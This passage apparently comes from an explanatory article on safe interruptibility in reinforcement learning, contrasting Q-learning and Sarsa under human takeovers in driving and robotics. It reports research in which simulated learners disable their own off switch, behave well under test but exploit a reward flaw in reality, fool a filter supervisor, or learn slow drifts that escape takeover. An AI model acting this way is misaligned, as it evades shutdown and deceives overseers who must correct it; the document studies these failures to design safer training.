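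Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard forms of reinforcement learning that differ in one term:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action the machine executes

Suppose that at step 61 of the running episode, the supervisor brakes and ends the drive instead of steering back. Braking has a value of 0, while steering left has a value of 0.14. Sarsa's target for step 60 is 0, because the supervisor braked next. Q-learning's target is 0.13, because the learner could have steered left. Sarsa lowers the position's value only because this supervisor stops cars there.

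Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets their aim and that standard Sarsa does not. A modified Sarsa meets it if its target uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the supervisor's action. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without learning action values, can also meet it.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always takes over at the road's edge would break the last condition. The proof therefore allows some interruptions to fail at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. One permitted schedule is

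probability that an interruption works = 1 − c/log(t)

Here t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, after a million steps the learner's own action would still go through on about 7% of the steps the supervisor wanted to control. A smaller c reduces this share but doesn't eliminate it. Failed takeovers are acceptable in a grid puzzle, but on a road each one could cause a crash, possibly with irreversible harm.

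The guarantee also applies to the end of training. In the original running episode, steering left is the best action at step 61, so Q-learning values step 60 at 0.13 even while the learner would still crash there. That value becomes accurate only once the learner can recover on its own.

### Learners that avoid or fool their supervisors

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested several algorithms in small artificial worlds. In one world, a learner could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could earn extra reward in either by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Before letting it act in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation and stopped it if it exploited the flaw there.

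Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor always caught it. Standard Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. An evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policies collect the most reward, behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's behaviour here because it made the faulty reward obvious, even though it collected less reward.

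In another simulated world, the learner could disable its own off switch. Standard Sarsa and the evolution strategy did so, while Q-learning did not. But Q-learning also walked into a bottle of whisky that made its later actions partly random, which the other two avoided. A learner that ignores changes to its actions can ignore damage to itself as well as interruptions.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a similar simulated agent that learned to go out of its way to disable a stop button. The proposed remedy is to switch the agent's inputs to a simulation when someone presses the button, so that it still appears to be collecting its reward. A car would need false camera images during every takeover, which would prevent it from learning from the correction.

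A driving policy could escape notice more simply, by drifting slowly. Suppose a supervisor takes over in 95% of sharp drifts but only half of slow ones. If each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.95 for a sharp drift and 0.5 for a slow one, so training favours slow drifts even if both bring the car equally close to the edge.

There is little direct evidence of such behaviour in robots trained on human takeovers, and none of the real-robot experiments described earlier reports a policy that learned to provoke rescues or hide its mistakes. Tests without help would expose reliance on rescue, but they are less likely to expose slow drifts that do not end in a crash, unless someone also measures how close the car came to the edge. In the closest reported case, which Langlois and Everitt cite from work by Saunders and colleagues, a learner found actions that fooled its supervisor,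 a trained software filter rather than a person.

There is more evidence for stalling, but mostly from simulations. Examples include HACO's motionless car and the simulated lander, mentioned earlier, that avoided takeovers by staying away from the ground. Gadipudi and colleagues also tested a method that penalises both the filter's interventions and getting too close to obstacles. In their hardest setting, robots using it reached only 11% of their goals and still collided in 44% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to the proximity penalty, because every route through a crowded space passes near something.

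The supervisor's habits affect the risk that a policy learns to stall. *UniIntervene* identifies slow, unproductive exploration, rather than catastrophic failure, as the main problem in supervised training on real robot arms. If the policy is penalized for takeovers, an operator who takes over when progress stops discourages stalling. A safety driver who worries mainly about crashes may leave a stationary car alone, so stalling would go unpenalized.

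### Indifference or avoidance

Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility aims to keep takeovers from changing what the learner prefers, whereas RLIF and HACO penalize takeovers so that the learner avoids them.

Indifference to takeovers makes sense because people take over for many reasons unrelated to bad driving. Kendall and colleagues' safety drivers sometimes took over because someone else needed the road. An indifferent learner also gains nothing by hiding a mistake or blocking a stop button, so people can stop it as often as they like without harming its training.

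A takeover can mark danger that the task reward leaves out, as the bell-pressing results suggest, so there is a case for training the policy to avoid takeovers. Luo and colleagues argue that the learner should avoid situations that call for a rescue rather than copy the rescue. Avoidance matters even more for a learner without a task reward, which would have nothing to learn from if it neither learned to avoid takeovers nor copied the corrections.

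The two aims can coexist if the penalty depends on what the car did rather than on whether someone stepped in. Developers could review the recordings and give the same penalty to the bad steering from step 50 and to similar drifts that the supervisor missed, but not penalise a takeover caused by roadworks. Avoiding the danger is then part of the task, so the policy can learn to do it even under a learning rule that is indifferent to interruptions. The review takes extra human effort and requires measurements that reveal the drifts the supervisor missed.

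Deleting the irrelevant takeovers, as Kendall and colleagues did with their "undo" command, is simpler, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted recordings can introduce a bias of its own. If safety drivers took over whenever it rained and the developers deleted those drives, the car would learn only from dry roads.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when a machine can affect whether its supervisor sees a problem or can act on it. A lane-keeping policy that controls only the wheel and pedals has few ways to do this, so penalising takeovers is a modest risk. The risk is greater for a robot that can move out of its operator's view. Its developers could penalise corrections of poor behaviour but not emergency stops, so that training gives the robot no reason to keep people from using the stop.
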